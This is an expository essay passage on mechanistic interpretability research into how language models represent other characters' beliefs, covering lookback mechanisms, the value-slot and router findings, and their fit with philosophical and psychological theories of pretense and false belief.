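Attention can retrieve information from an earlier token only if something at the later token matches it. At the later position t, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a *query*. At each earlier position s, it computes a *key* and a *value*. The weight that t gives to s is proportional to

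exp(q(t) · k(s) / √d)

where q(t) is the query, k(s) is the key and d is the length of each list. The product q(t) · k(s) is large when the query and the key match well. The values are the contents that the head then mixes, using these weights, and brings to position t.

In a *lookback*, the model copies one piece of information, the *source*, to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, the *address*, is stored alongside the *payload*, which is content the model may need later. The copy at the later token, the *pointer*, produces a query that matches the key from the address, so attention copies the payload to the later token.

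A coat check works much the same way. The attendant puts a number on the coat's hanger, gives the guest a ticket with the same number, and later uses the ticket to find the coat. The number on the hanger is the address, the ticket is the pointer and the coat is the payload.

This arrangement suits a transformer because it processes the word "beer" before it has any information about whether the question will be about Bob, Carla or neither. It can store an address with the drink and construct the pointer once the question arrives.

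In CausalToM the sources are *ordering IDs*, an idea from earlier work by Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui. An ordering ID encodes whether something comes first or second among things of its type, regardless of its name. Bob is character 1, the bottle is object 1 and beer is state 1. Carla, the cup and coffee are character 2, object 2 and state 2.

If the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model finds the answer as follows:

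1. At the token "beer", it gathers copies of the ordering IDs for Bob and the bottle. They form the address "character 1, object 1". The payload next to it is beer's own ordering ID, "state 1".
2. At the token "coffee", it likewise forms the address "character 2, object 2", with the payload "state 2".
3. When the question arrives, the model copies "character 1" and "object 1" to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". These copies are the pointer.
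4. The pointer matches the address at "beer", so attention brings "state 1" to the colon. This completes the *binding lookback*.
5. "State 1" now serves as a new pointer. It matches the copy of "state 1" at "beer", where the payload this time is the word itself.
6. Attention brings the word to the colon, and the model answers "beer". This is the *answer lookback*.

The model thus retrieves the drink's place in the story before it retrieves the drink. If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "character 1, object 2", which matches neither address. Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode covers only the cases with a match, so it does not explain how the model answers "unknown".

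### An answer from neither run

Prakash and colleagues tested this account with interchange interventions, mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model already answered correctly. At each layer, they measured how often a swap produced the answer that the lookback account predicts.

The most informative experiment changes the activations at the final colon. Suppose the original story is the one above and the question is about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee" (state 2). In the donor story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea" (state 1). The researchers run the original story but replace the activations at the colon with those from the donor run.

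When they made the swap after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because the donor run had already retrieved the word and the swap carried it over. But when they made the swap anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both stories, and the donor story does not mention it.

The lookback account predicts this result. In the middle layers, the activations at the colon contain the pointer "state 1" and not yet the word "tea". Once transplanted into the original run, the pointer leads to the first drink in the original story, beer. The answer would have been "tea" if the transplanted activations had contained the drink itself, and would have stayed "coffee" if they had contained nothing relevant.

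Other swaps located the earlier steps. In the table, the correct answer to the original question is again "coffee".

| Where the researchers replaced activations | Layers with a clear effect | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon, before the model retrieves the word | 34–52 | beer |
| Final colon, after the model retrieves the word | after 56 | tea |
| The two drinks, using a donor story with the sentences in reverse order | 33–38 | beer |
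| Characters and containers, while keeping the activations at the drinks fixed | 20–34 | beer |
| Characters and containers, while letting the activations at the drinks change | no strong effect | usually still coffee |

The experiments in the last two rows test whether the pointer and the address have a common source. A guest gets the wrong coat if someone changes the number on the ticket but not on the hanger, but still gets the right coat if both numbers change together. Similarly, changing the ordering IDs of the characters and containers switched the answer only when the researchers kept the addresses at the drinks fixed.

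Replacing all the activations at a token also transfers a lot of irrelevant information. The researchers therefore looked for a smaller set of directions in the activations that would have the same effect. They replaced only that part, using

h(new) = W h(donor) + (I − W) h(original)

where W keeps the chosen directions and I − W keeps everything else. They trained the choice of directions on 80 examples to produce the predicted answer and checked it on 80 further examples. Complete swaps, which involve no such choice, gave the predicted answers at the same layers.

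### When one character can see another

In some CausalToM stories, two extra sentences state that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his. Bob now has a belief about the cup, so the model should answer "coffee" instead of "unknown". Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*, to explain how the model does this.

On their account, the model creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence about who can see whom, encoding the relation between the observer, Bob, and the person he observes, Carla. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. When the two match, attention retrieves information about Carla, which the model can use to answer the question about Bob.

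Prakash and colleagues used donor stories in which the observer could see the other character, and tested whether swaps changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing only the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23. Replacing only the question and the tokens after it worked after layer 31. Neither swap worked alone between layers 23 and 31, but replacing both together worked from layer 10 onward. They conclude that, between layers 23 and 31, each single swap changes only the pointer or only the address, so the two no longer match.

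This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the other lookbacks. The results would look much the same if the model used no pointer and moved information about visibility to the question gradually, over several layers. Halfway through, a swap at either place would transfer only part of the information, while a swap at both would transfer all of it. The "beer" experiment produces an answer that comes from neither run, but no visibility experiment does.

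It is also unclear what the payload is. When the researchers blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the model gave the predicted answer less often, so it seems to fetch something important from those sentences. The researchers speculate that this is Carla's ordering ID, which the model could then use to look up what she put in the cup.

### Other stories and other models

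Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on CausalToM, and only three scored above 80% both with and without visibility sentences: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Gemma-3-27B scored 53% without visibility sentences and 39% with them. The researchers intervened only on the three successful models, and only on questions those models answered correctly. Their results show how a model can succeed at this task, but not why other models fail or what goes wrong when a successful model makes a mistake.

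The lookback pattern also appeared in the 405B model and in Qwen, though the researchers tested only complete swaps in these two models, again with 80 examples per experiment. All three models could handle three-character stories without visibility sentences, and Qwen used the same binding and answer lookbacks for these. None reliably solved the three-character stories with visibility sentences.

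It is unclear when in training models acquire these abilities. Before instruction training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 87% without visibility sentences and 43% with them. The instruction-trained version scored 96% without them and 91% with them. Instruction training might build part of the mechanism, or it might only help the model follow the rules in the prompt. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that attention heads for reasoning about beliefs emerge gradually across training checkpoints, and concludes that models acquire this ability during pretraining.

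Prakash and colleagues also ran some of their experiments on BigToM, which includes false beliefs such as Noor's. They took activations from a story whose answer was "thrilling plot" and put them into a second story whose answer was "almond milk". When they did this at layers 33 to 51, Llama-3-70B-Instruct tended to answer "oat milk", the other option in the second story. Again, this was not the answer to either story, which suggests that the answer lookback also works when a character may be mistaken.

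But the model encoded the pointer along different directions in its activations for BigToM and CausalToM. It seems to carry out similar steps in both cases but store the information in different forms. The researchers regard the BigToM results as preliminary because the stories do not allow all the necessary swaps.

Ordering IDs may also be only one of several ways models find things in a text. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two alternatives to retrieval by position. In *lexical* retrieval, the model finds the group that contains the name in the question. In *reflexive* retrieval, it uses a pointer to the answer word itself, which fails if researchers transplant it into a text without that word. A reflexive pointer to "tea" would have failed in the "beer" experiment because the text did not contain "tea". The result is therefore good evidence that the model uses position, but we cannot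 tell from stories with two or three characters whether a model relies on it as heavily in a novel.

All three models date from 2024 and answered immediately in these experiments. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, and attention can then draw on those steps as well as on the story. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested such models on modified false-belief problems and found that they were consistently wrong on only two of the modifications. On one of these, Claude's summary of its reasoning described the problem as "a classic false belief task", although the modification meant that it no longer was one. These tests measured only behavior, so they do not show whether the models used lookbacks.

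### False beliefs, photographs and Python lists

The most direct follow-up is Sahin, Webb and Frankland's *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026). They studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models in which Prakash and colleagues had found lookbacks, and repeated some of the analysis in Gemma-2-27B. In some of their stories, a character has a false belief. For example, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice would go back to Elm Avenue to find it.

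They compared these stories with two tasks that do not involve anyone's belief. In one, the question is what a photograph shows after the real truck has moved, much like Zaitchik's Polaroid task for children. The other uses short Python programs. If a program makes *b* a copy of list *a* and then changes *a*, *b* keeps the old value, but if *b* is another name for *a*, *b* changes too.

The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time at the last token and measured how far this shifted the model's answer. In Qwen, one group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, and another group, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When a replacement changed both the correct answer and whether the belief was out of date, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when each changed alone (correlation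 0.98).

Largely the same heads responded in all three tasks. The researchers measured how the output of 22 of these heads differed, on average, between up-to-date and out-of-date photographs, and added that difference to the heads' output during belief questions. This shifted the model's preference between the two locations slightly more than adding the difference from belief stories did, while the difference from Python programs had about three-quarters of the belief-story effect. Transfer in other directions was weaker; on Python questions, for example, the difference from belief stories had only 36% of the effect of the one from Python. The researchers found no heads specific to beliefs, but did not rule them out.

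Sahin and colleagues suggest that their results and the lookback account describe different parts of one process. A signal that the belief is out of date would select the old location over the current one, and a lookback would then retrieve the old location's name. Steele and colleagues also describe how a model selects between belief and reality, which they attribute to a small *router* that reads from a shared *value slot*.

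To test their suggestion, Sahin and colleagues changed the out-of-date signal just before layer 42 and measured where 26 of the retrieval heads attended. In false-belief stories, the heads' attention moved from mostly the old location to mostly the current one, but the model's answer switched to the current location in only 5% of cases. When the researchers added the signal to true-belief stories, the answer switched in 31% of cases. Restoring the heads' original queries undid 21% of the shift in the model's preference in the false-belief stories and 58% in the true-belief stories. For control heads, the figures were 5% and 7%. Attention therefore explains part of the signal's effect on the answer, but the signal must also affect the answer in other ways.

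A test with only two locations cannot easily distinguish a pointer to the old location from a general bias away from the current one. The same doubt applies to the "beer" experiment, where beer is the only other drink in the story. The lookback tests with three characters help, because a bias away from the correct drink would not determine which of the other two the model chooses. Sahin and colleagues propose similar tests for false beliefs, with three or more locations or with two characters who remember different locations.

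## Which of the three accounts a transformer resembles

Leslie, Perner, and Nichols and Stich wrote about people, not transformers, but each account has consequences for how a system stores and uses the content "the cup is blue" when Anna believes it and the cup is red. Researchers can test some of these consequences by changing a model's activations. The most direct evidence comes from two studies that Steele and colleagues released in July 2026. One examines belief in depth, and the other compares belief with fiction, counterfactuals and the past.

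### Six questions

Here, a content is *non-actual* if a text or a thought assigns it to someone's belief, a story, a picture or a supposition instead of to the real situation. The table gives the answers we can expect from Leslie's decoupling account, Perner's account of representing something as a representation, and Nichols and Stich's box account. Supporters of each account might dispute some of the answers given for it.

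| Question | Decoupling | Representing as a representation | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do actual and non-actual contents use one code? | Yes. The same concepts appear inside and outside the quotation marks. | Probably. A child reasons from Maxi's file as if it were her own. | Yes |
| What keeps a non-actual content apart? | A mark on the stored copy | The model or file it belongs to | Its causal role |
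| Is there a separate store? | Not necessarily | Yes, in the form of separate models or files | A separate role, but not necessarily a separate place |
| Do ordinary inferences run on non-actual contents? | Yes, and the conclusions keep the mark. | Yes | Yes, with the usual inference mechanism and UpDater |
| Does belief differ from fiction? | Only in the attitude concept | Yes. Only false belief requires the idea of being wrong. | Not in the workspace |
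| Must the system represent anything as capable of being false? | No | Yes, to understand false belief | No |

All three accounts predict that own and attributed beliefs share one code and that ordinary inference operates on both, so finding this in a transformer would not favor any of them. It would, however, count against the idea that a system needs a special language for other people's beliefs.

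Leslie's quotation marks and Nichols and Stich's box are also hard to tell apart in children, because we can observe only how pretend contents affect what a child says and does. With a transformer, researchers can also find out where in the computation the processing of actual and non-actual contents diverges.

Steele and colleagues suggest that a model might store a tagged value, in effect "blue, and it's Anna's belief", or might store values without marking whose belief each one is and select the right one when a question comes. A tagged value would resemble Leslie's marked copy, while selecting at the question fits better with the idea that contents differ only in how the system uses them.

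Perner's account makes the most distinctive prediction. A system that understands false belief should treat Anna's belief as a mistaken belief about the real cup's color, but it doesn't need to do anything similar to follow a novel in which the cup is blue.

### The value slot

For the belief study, Steele and colleagues used the text about Anna and her cup. They asked models about her belief and the story facts ("In fact the cup is"), and also gave them an open query, "The cup is", which does not specify a frame. Models without instruction training tended to repeat the last color, so the researchers put a few worked examples before the text. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns so that a model could not succeed by copying their form.

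The researchers then looked for the part of the activations that controls the answer, using a method called *Distributed Alignment Search*:

1. They choose a layer and a token, and begin with a small set of directions in the activations there, all at right angles to one another.
2. They run the model on an original text and on a donor text with another color. They replace only the part of the original activations that lies along the chosen directions, as Prakash and colleagues did in their lookback experiments.
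3. They adjust the directions, but not the model, until the replacement reliably changes the answer to the donor's color.
4. They test the finished set on texts that they did not use in step 3.

Such a set of directions is called a *subspace*. The subspaces for stated and inferred beliefs had eight directions each, very few compared with the thousands of numbers at each position.

To find out whether belief and reality share a subspace, the researchers trained one on questions about Anna's belief and applied it to questions about the story facts, and then did the reverse. They measured how much of its effect it kept, roughly as

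transfer = (E(other) − E(random)) / (E(own) − E(random))

where E(own) is the subspace's effect on the type of question it was for, E(other) is its effect on the other type, and E(random) is the effect of a random subspace of the same size. A transfer of 1 means that the subspace works equally well on both types, and 0 means that it does no better than chance on the other one.

| Model | Correct answers about belief / story facts | Transfer of the value slot | Largest effect of the wrong router |
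|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% / 100% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% / 97% | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% / 97% | 0.87 | 0.01 |

The directions that control a model's answers about Anna thus control its answers about reality almost as well. These shared directions are the value slot. The result held in five layers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the 14-billion-parameter version gave a similar figure, 0.94, when the texts described materials instead of colors.

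The text has two color words at two tokens, and the model uses the same directions for both, so the value slot is not a single container that holds one color at a time, as the word "slot" may suggest. It is like the top line of a library's catalog cards. The cards for two books both have the author's name on that line, so someone who knows this can change the author on either card.

Models also use the slot for beliefs they have to infer. In another type of text, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. A subspace for stated beliefs also controlled answers about what Carol thinks, and a subspace for inferred beliefs controlled answers about stated ones. Transfer was 0.74 to 0.97 in models without instruction training. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.89 from inferred to stated beliefs but only 0.47 from stated to inferred. The models' representations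 of the two kinds of belief therefore overlap but are not identical.

They also respond differently to changes in the text. When the researchers changed which painter Carol had seen, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief and the researchers added a sentence about who saw what, the answer stayed the same.

A behavioral test of GPT-4o mini combined the two. The text stated what color a character believed an object to be, then said that someone painted it another color. The model gave the new color as the character's belief 91% of the time if she saw the painting happen, and the old color 84% of the time if she did not. Nichols and Stich's UpDater should revise a description of someone else's world in this way, but the researchers did not examine the model's activations in this test.

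### The router

If the slot encodes Anna's color and the real color in the same way, something else has to determine which one the model gives. Steele and colleagues found it at the last token of the query. They ran the model on a second text, the *anchor*, which also described a belief, but about a different object in a different color. They then copied a small part of the activations at the anchor's last query token into the same position in the original run.

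Suppose the query is "The cup is" and the anchor is about someone who believes that a bowl is green. The models usually complete this query with the cup's real color, red. If the copied part carries a color, the model should now answer "green". If it selects a frame, the model should answer "blue", the color Anna believes the cup to be.

The models answered with the believed color, not the anchor's color, in all 90 test items. An anchor about reality had the opposite effect, changing the answer from the believed color to the real one in every case. All three models in the table behaved this way.

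The belief router and the reality router are subspaces nearly at right angles to each other. Using the wrong router had at most 16% of the right one's effect in these models, below the 30% limit the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it does not depend on one verb.

They then removed the routers from ordinary runs without copying anything in. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced correct answers about the story facts from 100% to 2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, they fell from 60% to 0% and from 77% to 2%, respectively. The models' answers shifted toward the color from the other frame. Removing the wrong router or eight random directions made little difference.

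The color words also carry information about the frame, even though the value slot does not select it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the activations at a color word classified the word as belonging to Anna's belief or to reality, without error in layers 1 to 28. So a model can store a "belief" label along with "blue", in directions outside the value slot.

A probe cannot show that the model uses this label, but there is reason to suspect it does. The keys at "blue" and "red" must differ for the belief router to direct attention to "blue", and a frame label would make them differ. The router would then resemble the pointer in a lookback, and the label would be part of the address. Steele and colleagues consider the link to the pointer possible, but they changed only the residual stream and did not test the queries and keys.

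### Could the search have invented the mechanism?

The search might have found directions that the model never normally uses. To guard against this, Steele and colleagues restrict the search to simple subspaces, compare these with random ones, and rely on results that the search was not designed to produce. For example, the search selected the value slot for its effect on answers about Anna, but the slot also affected answers about reality, which the procedure did not require.

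The removal experiment is the best of these controls because it disrupts ordinary runs, but it covers only the routers, and only in two models. Qwen2.5-7B was also a poor subject for it, since it answered only 60% of the belief questions correctly before the removal.

One control failed in the Qwen models. Copying a belief anchor into a query that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. The researchers attribute this to the anchors putting the model in a slightly unnatural state. In Mistral the test was uninformative, because the answer stayed correct 67% of the time when the router was copied and 63% when a random subspace was. Copying in a router can clearly switch the frame, but it also has some unintended effects.

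The texts are also very simple, with only a few names, objects and colors, and the answer is nearly always a single color word. The belief study's interventions used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models from OpenAI and Google also solved the task in which a character sees only one painter, but the researchers could not access those models' activations. We therefore don't know whether the same division between slot and router exists in the largest models, or in any model processing a long story.

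### Fauconnier's mental spaces

Theories of language also differ on the table's question about belief and fiction. In *Mental Spaces*, the linguist Gilles Fauconnier treats beliefs, pictures, stories, hypotheses and past times all as *mental spaces*, which are small, partial descriptions that people build as they talk and think. People set up new spaces with expressions such as "he thinks", "maybe" and "if".

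In one of his examples, Achilles chases a tortoise that he thinks is slow. In fact it is fast, and if it had been slow, he would have caught it. A listener needs a base space in which the tortoise is fast, a belief space in which it is slow, and a counterfactual space in which it is slow and Achilles catches it. Each new space inherits the contents of its parent space unless something contradicts them, so the listener doesn't have to be told that the animal in Achilles' belief is still a tortoise. Nichols and Stich use much the same default when they suppose that a child's description of Maxi's world starts from the child's own beliefs.

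Fauconnier also explains why two names for one person are not always interchangeable in belief reports. Suppose someone introduces James Bond to Ursula as a wealthy tea importer, and she finds him handsome. A speaker can truthfully say that Ursula thinks the top British spy is handsome, although she would not put it that way. The speaker uses a description from the base space to pick out Bond's counterpart in Ursula's belief space. According to Fauconnier, the same ambiguity arises with films, past times and counterfactuals. If so, the match Leslie noticed between pretense and belief reports may come from a general feature of non-actual contexts, and be weak evidence about whether pretenders think about minds.

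In their second July study, Steele and colleagues tested whether language models treat such contexts alike. They trained an eight-direction router on one type of context, such as "if things were different, the flower would be white", and applied it unchanged to others, such as "Alice believes the flower is green" and "yesterday the flower was blue". Average transfer between types was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Qwen and Falcon only just passed the threshold of 0.7 that the team had set in advance. A router trained on the past controlled answers about the future in 81% to 90% of cases, compared with about 30% for random subspaces.

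Fiction was a partial exception, because routers trained on paintings transferred less well. Belief was not an exception, since the routers for belief and counterfactuals had at least as much in common as routers for other pairs of contexts from different families.

These results support Fauconnier's grouping, but the evidence that belief is not a special case comes from models with only about 3 billion parameters. The belief study also found that Qwen2.5-3B could not reliably keep Anna's belief apart from reality when the two conflicted, which is the hardest part of handling belief.

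The tests also contrasted the real color with only one alternative, so a router that selects any color other than the real one would pass them, even if it did not distinguish a belief from a painting. When a text contained more than one non-actual value, models used separate routers. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", where her present belief differs, they had one router for her past belief and another for her present one, with no measurable transfer between them, though both used the same value slot. But in a behavioral test with "Alice might believe the cup is blue", models usually gave the color she actually believed, so they did not keep every context separate.

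### Beliefs about beliefs

Steele and colleagues found a similar pattern for *second-order* beliefs, or beliefs about someone's belief. In one text, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the value slot for ordinary beliefs also controlled these answers, with a transfer of 0.90. Transfer in the opposite direction was 1.00.

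To test the router, the researchers needed a text in which the second-order belief, the ordinary belief and reality each involved a different color. Only one of their models, Qwen2.5-14B without instruction training, handled this text well enough. It used separate routers for second-order and ordinary beliefs, and neither router had any effect on questions about the other kind of belief.

The evidence for the shared slot therefore comes from one model, and the evidence for the new router comes from another. Steele and colleagues present both as preliminary. If the pattern holds up, a model would handle "Anna thinks Ben thinks" by selecting from a larger set of frames, without needing to build a special representation of the cup's color for each additional mind.

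### Quotation marks or late selection

The shared value slot is consistent with Leslie's theory, in which only the quotation marks distinguish a pretend content from an ordinary one. On that theory, "blue" should look the same whether it is the color in Anna's belief or the real color, and a separate sign should mark which it is. The frame label at the color word could be that sign. A supporter of Leslie could therefore say that the model stores "blue" in quotation marks and that the router reads them.

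However, there is no evidence yet that this label suspends the usual effects of a content, as the marks in Leslie's theory do from the moment the child makes the copy. In the model, changing a choice made at the end of the query is enough to change the answer from "red" to "blue". The experiments also don't show the model making and altering a copy of anything, since the text supplies both colors.

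The router more closely resembles the selection process in Leslie's later work, which selects among candidate contents and starts from what the child herself takes to be true. Models also usually complete the open query "The cup is" with the real color, but this is weak evidence of a similar default, since an English speaker would normally take that sentence to be about the real cup. Unlike the router, which selects between Anna's belief and the story facts, Leslie's process selects what to attribute to one person.

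Leslie's most controversial claim was that a pretender's representation includes an agent and the concept PRETEND. The experiments by Prakash and colleagues show models linking a content to a particular character, but neither their study nor the two by Steele and colleagues isolates an attitude, such as pretending or believing. The second July study covered nine types of context, including dreams, films and reported speech, but not pretending. A better test would use a text in which Anna pretends that the cup is blue while Ben believes it is. If a model's activations distinguished the two attitudes, and changing the activations that did so altered its predictions of what Anna and Ben will do next, the model would have something like Leslie's attitude concepts.

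### Difference and error

Perner's account of what younger children can do fits these models fairly well. A model that can answer questions about either Anna's belief or the real cup is like a child who keeps several descriptions of one situation, or separate mental files for herself and Maxi, and uses the right one for each question.

The best case for metarepresentation in Perner's stricter sense comes from Sahin and colleagues, who found attention heads that respond when a belief is out of date. The signal concerns how a representation relates to the current situation, which is close to what Perner requires. It also seems fairly abstract. In the stories, an outdated belief always pointed to the location mentioned first, so the heads might have been tracking position. The Python programs let the researchers vary the two separately. The heads' outputs correlated strongly (0.85) with whether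 a list was copied or merely renamed, and much less with the position of the answer.

But the same heads respond to outdated photographs and copied lists, which are not wrong about anything. An outdated photograph is still correct about the past, as Perner and Leekam pointed out, and a copied list is not supposed to match later changes to the original. A signal common to all these cases tracks difference from the present situation, and does not show that a model represents Alice as *mistaken* about where the truck is.

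Signposts would make a better comparison than photographs, because an outdated signpost misrepresents the present. If a model had a concept like the one Perner describes, it should use some shared mechanism for beliefs and signposts that it does not use for photographs. Sahin and colleagues did not test signposts. They note that in humans, a region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes responds more to false beliefs than to matching photographs, maps or signs, so people may have some specialized mechanism that these experiments did not find in models.

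The routers don't provide the missing evidence, because a model can select "blue" for Anna and "red" for reality without representing her belief as an attempt to get the real color right, much as a reader can look up two entries in a table without noticing that they conflict.

### Whether a router makes a box

Nichols and Stich's account fits the late selection best. In their account, a box is a causal role, so a system can use two contents differently even when they have the same form. The value slot gives "blue" and "red" the same form, and the routers determine which color affects the answer. The second July study also found that one type of router works across beliefs, counterfactuals and the past, as we might expect if one workspace serves them all. Stich and Tarzia say that the Possible World Box contributes to counterfactual reasoning and understanding other people, as well as pretense.

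The role in their theory is much broader, though. Contents of the Possible World Box are used in inference and updating, and they affect action through conditional beliefs. The router experiments show only that a frame can determine which color word comes next.

Models can draw conclusions within a non-actual context. In a behavioral test from the second July study, a rule determined the colors of eight objects in a painting. The larger models gave the right painted color 90% to 100% of the time, compared with 31% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

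But another experiment in that study suggests that a model can report one thing and reason from another. A text gave an object's color and a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing one subspace always changed the color the model reported and never changed who got the object. Changing a second subspace always changed who got the object and changed the reported color in only 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where changing the first subspace also changed who got the object about half the time.

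This doesn't fit well with a simple comparison to boxes. If someone's Possible World Box contains *the cup is blue* and the UpDater replaces this with *the cup is red*, both her description of the cup and her conclusions about it should change. In Qwen, an intervention can change the reported color while the conclusion still depends on the old one. The researchers could also have found two separate points where the model reads the same color word, so the result doesn't rule out a common source. But the value slot, as the experiments measure it, is not yet the content of a box.

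There is little sign of a separate store either. In texts with two objects, the researchers could read the other object's colors from the activations at one object's name almost as well as that object's own colors. The small advantage for the object's own colors disappeared after about 16 unrelated sentences. The model seems to retrieve a color from the earlier text when a query needs it, rather than keep a standing description of Anna's world. Nichols and Stich could accept this, since they never claimed that a box is a place. Anyone who sees the Possible World Box as a description that grows as a game continues will find the resemblance weaker.

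The comparison is also limited because "reality" in these texts means the facts of an invented story. A person who reads "In reality the cup is red" in such a story imagines a red cup without coming to believe that one exists. On Nichols and Stich's account, both colors would therefore be in her Possible World Box, with a description of Anna's world inside the description of the story. The reality router is not a Belief Box, even if boxes are only causal roles, because it selects facts about the story.

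## Where the separation fails, in people and in language models

A child who says that Maxi will look in the drawer has put her own knowledge in place of his belief. Adults rarely make this mistake outright, but they don't keep the two perfectly separate either. Contents can leak in three ways:

- A person's own knowledge can distort the belief she attributes to someone else.
- Someone else's belief can distort her own judgment.
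- She can come to believe something that she met only in a story, or that she knew to be false when she read it.

The timing of the leak also matters in a language model. While a model processes a text about Anna's cup, attention can still draw on the words "Anna believes". Training changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it processes every text, and the training text is no longer available when someone later asks a question. A model that learned a claim from a novel during training can treat it as fiction only if the weights also store that it was fiction.

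### Quarantining and mirroring

Pretense has to draw on belief to some extent. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler distinguishes *quarantining*, which keeps events in a pretense from affecting what the pretender believes, from *mirroring*, in which anything the pretense leaves open follows the real world. A child at a pretend tea party mirrors reality when she infers that an upturned cup has spilled, and quarantines the pretend spill when she doesn't fetch a cloth. *Pretense and imagination* (Liao and Gendler, 2011) gives a similar example, in which a block that stands for a car can uproot a pretend tree.

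Attributing beliefs also requires both mirroring and quarantining. Nichols and Stich suppose that a child assumes by default that Maxi shares her beliefs, which is mirroring. If her knowledge of the drawer distorts the belief she attributes to him, she has mirrored too much. If his belief affects her own judgment, or a story changes what she believes, quarantining has failed.

### The curse of knowledge

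People who know something tend to overestimate how likely others are to think or act as if they knew it too. Psychologists call this the *curse of knowledge*. In 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom tested adults on a harder version of the Maxi task, which *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) describes and repeats. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four, so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container.

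Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container gave, on average, a 34% chance that Vicki would look there first. Those who knew only that Denise had moved the violin somewhere gave 23%. For the blue container, the figures were 59% and 71%. Vicki knew equally little in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the participants knew. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container, which stood elsewhere, had no such effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's knowledge distorts their predictions when they can find a reason Vicki might act on it, such as the red container's position.

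Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven experiments with larger samples than the original study and found a much weaker effect. Knowing that the violin was in the red container raised that container's rating by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. In two of the experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also gave the red one somewhat higher ratings, which a bias toward the violin's true location cannot explain. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that people may find it hard to keep several conflicting locations in mind.

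Leslie's selection process best explains a small bias of this kind. If a person doesn't fully suppress her own belief, which is the default, it will keep some influence. Perner's conceptual change cannot explain the bias, since these adults know that beliefs can be false. The same bias may contribute to children's errors, as *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* argues, because younger children pass as often as older ones when the task doesn't require them to overcome the bias.

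### "Do I believe that?"

In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested language models for a related failure. Their benchmark, KaBLE, includes questions about the beliefs of the user and of characters called James and Mary. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is "yes" whether or not X is true, but models answered "no" more often when X was false.

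Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave this task to ten models with publicly available weights, including several from the recent Qwen 3.5 family. When the user said "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

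The models' written reasoning suggests that they make these errors because they check whether X is true. Responses that mainly did this made up 43% of the sample and were right on only 25% of false claims, compared with 76% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim then tested whether checking causes the errors. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37%.

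This is a closer parallel to the Maxi task than the texts about Anna's cup are, because the competing content comes from the model's training, whereas both of the cup's colors come from the text. The instruction works somewhat like the word "first", which helps three-year-olds predict where a character will look. Both results fit Leslie's idea that a default interferes with an ability that is already present.

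However, a model that has stopped checking facts can get every question right by repeating the user's statement. The models' errors also differ from the curse of knowledge. Birch and Bloom's participants understood that they were predicting Vicki's behavior but gave too much weight to the violin's real location. The models often seem to answer whether X is true instead. A test that asked what the user would do next could distinguish these two kinds of error.

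Nguyen and Salim also reduced the model's attention to the claim while it answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging the same claims false fell slightly, from 83% to 80%. The other models improved little or not at all. The study did not include the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

### Other people's beliefs

The opposite leak is harder to demonstrate in people. In *The social sense* (Kovács, Téglás and Endress, 2010), adults watched animated scenes in which a ball rolled behind a screen, sometimes with a character present. When the screen dropped, they had to react if they saw the ball. The character's belief about the ball was irrelevant to this task, yet it affected how quickly people reacted, much as their own belief did. Kovács and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds were also sensitive to the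 character's belief.

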